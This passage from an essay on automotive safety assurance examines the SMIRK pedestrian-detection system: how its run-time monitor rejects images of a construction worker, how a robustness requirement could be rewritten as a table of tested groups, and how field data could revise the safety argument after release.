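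Because a rejection lasts for the rest of an encounter, the consequences on the road depend on how the rejections are distributed across encounters. The worker appears in 616 recorded sequences, and the longest contain about 400 images of him between 10 and 50 m from the car. The 2,546 rejections could therefore come from as few as seven sequences or affect all 616. If they come from seven, SMIRK would fail to recognise him in about 1% of encounters, and if they affect all 616, it would stop recognising him at some point in every encounter. Anyone could check the distribution using the public images.

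When SMIRK's monitor rejects an image, the car does not brake. The safety case describes this as the acceptable response because the driver remains in control. That is reasonable for a traffic cone, but rejecting an image of an unfamiliar pedestrian turns a successful detection into a miss. The monitor therefore supports the claim that SMIRK avoids ghost braking, but even a perfect one couldn't support the claim that SMIRK finds pedestrians outside the tested cells.

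The monitor is also poorly suited to detecting that the car has left its ODD. The developers first gave it the whole camera image. That version showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog but could not separate simple shapes from people, because the background took up most of the image. So they switched to the contents of the detector's box, stretched to the average proportions of a pedestrian. This improved rejection of cones and cubes, but the monitor now receives little of the scene around the person.

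Developers could use two monitors instead of one. A whole-image monitor could warn the driver that emergency braking is unreliable in the present conditions. A monitor for the box could reduce the braking force, instead of cancelling the braking, when it flags a person as unfamiliar. The premise would be that the car warns the driver when it is outside the tested conditions and responds cautiously to doubtful detections, which is a weaker claim but easier to defend.

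### Replacing "irrespective of" with a list

In the York proposal that also produced the 252-cell camera grid, Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that developers should attach to each performance requirement the conditions under which it must hold, rather than write separate robustness requirements. Their example requires a detector to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 m away "under all conditions defined in" a numbered entry of a table. The first entry describes a camera with no defects, and later ones add scratches, dirt or a displaced sensor. Together, the entries should cover everything the developers intend the system to handle.

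Shahbeigi and colleagues apply this only to camera damage, but the same form suits clothing. Their example also sets no numerical target, so a single miss under any listed condition would breach it. With a target added, SYS-ROB-REQ4 could read:

*For upright pedestrians within 50 m, in the camera's view and inside the ODD, the pedestrian recognition component shall miss no more than 7% of each group in the table below. Testers shall show this with 95% confidence, using people drawn at random from the group.*

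| Group | SMIRK's approximate miss rate, monitor on | Figures in the verification images |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in office or casual clothes | 0.3% | 1 |
| Adults in construction workwear | 9% | 1 |
| Children in everyday clothes | 0.9% | 1 |
| Adults carrying or pushing something large | no result | 0 |
| Anyone else | no result | 0 |

The original requirement let SMIRK's developers report success from an average. Under the new version, SMIRK fails for construction workers, and the table shows that nobody has tested it with prams or umbrellas. It also can't pass for the other two groups yet, because one simulated figure is far fewer than the dozens of people that 95% confidence requires. A regulator or buyer can dispute a particular row more easily than the word "appearance".

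The list also has no row for a child in reflective clothing with a school bag, the combination that most cars failed on in ADAC's test. The row for "anyone else" reduces this problem, because a tester who draws people at random will include some of the missing cases, but rare outfits will hardly affect that row's result. There is also a moral objection that a list lets a company say it never promised to recognise someone in a wedding dress, whereas "irrespective of appearance" at least expresses a duty towards every pedestrian. Developers can meet this objection by keeping the original sentence as the goal and using the table to report their progress.

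A list can also cover more than the system can handle. *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer, gives example limits for a bounded claim: people between 50 and 250 cm tall, 3 to 50 m away and less than half hidden. On SMIRK's camera, someone 50 cm tall would be only nine pixels high at 50 m. Fraunhofer says that developers need to investigate before they fix such limits. The projection formula is a good place to start.

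Hawkins, who is also an author of the York proposal, uses the same form of requirement in the BSI example. The stop-sign detector must reach its target over a table of six features:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | 4 |
| Fog | 4 |
| Angle of glare | 4 |
| Ambient light | 3 |
| Part of the sign hidden | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | 3 |

The data must represent every viable combination, and there are up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 of them. The example's data set has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or roughly 1,200 per kind. Even spread perfectly, that is less than one image per combination for an average sign, before the developers set any aside for testing. A list of conditions makes a requirement testable in principle, but the developers still need images for every viable combination. Hawkins fills the gaps with synthetic images, so his argument again depends on how well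 those represent real ones.

### Revising the argument after release

Once cars with the detector are on the road, developers can look for evidence against each premise.

| Premise | Evidence against it | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right dimensions | missed people share a property that the grid lacks | add the property and test it |
| Uniform cells | misses gather in one part of a cell | divide the cell |
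| Representative images | the detector misses more people on the road than in matching test images | collect new images and raise the estimate of d |
| Correct pass mark | the detector meets its target, but cars brake too late | set a target per encounter |
| Run-time check | the monitor rejects pedestrians or accepts images from outside the ODD | retrain it or change how the car responds |

As Hawkins summarises it, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to account for weaknesses observed in use when managing their data, and to plan design measures against weaknesses that appear after release. If the system meets a requirement in only part of its input space, they must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. His example stops before release, so it doesn't show how to collect the evidence.

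Rejected images are the easiest source to use. If a car saved every image that its monitor rejected, a developer could review a sample each week. In SMIRK's verification images, 92% of the correct detections that the monitor cancelled were of the construction worker. In a random sample of 20 of these cancelled detections, about 18 would show him, which would make the cause easy to notice.

Misses are harder to collect because the detector produces nothing to save. When the detector recognises someone at 20 m, software can trace that person back through the earlier images and check whether the detector missed them at 45 m. This produces labelled misses from ordinary driving. Hard braking by the driver can also reveal a miss, if the radar reports an object ahead and the detector has found nobody. Both methods overlook a pedestrian whom the detector never recognises and for whom the driver doesn't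 brake, unless there is a collision. Miss rates from field data are therefore likely to be too low, especially for the people the detector handles worst.

A company also shouldn't release a weak system on the promise that monitoring will reveal its faults, because pedestrians would be the ones harmed while those faults were being found. The company can collect much of the same evidence before release by running the detector in cars without connecting it to the brakes.

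Each correction also affects the evidence that came before it. If SMIRK's developers retrained the monitor with pictures of the construction worker, he could no longer be an independent test of unfamiliar clothing, and they would need other people in workwear to check the repair. A retrained detector may also miss people whom the old one found, so the developers would have to repeat the tests in the other cells. Borg and colleagues suggest SMIRK as a platform for studying dynamic safety cases, which developers update as the system changes, and how much old evidence developers can reuse.
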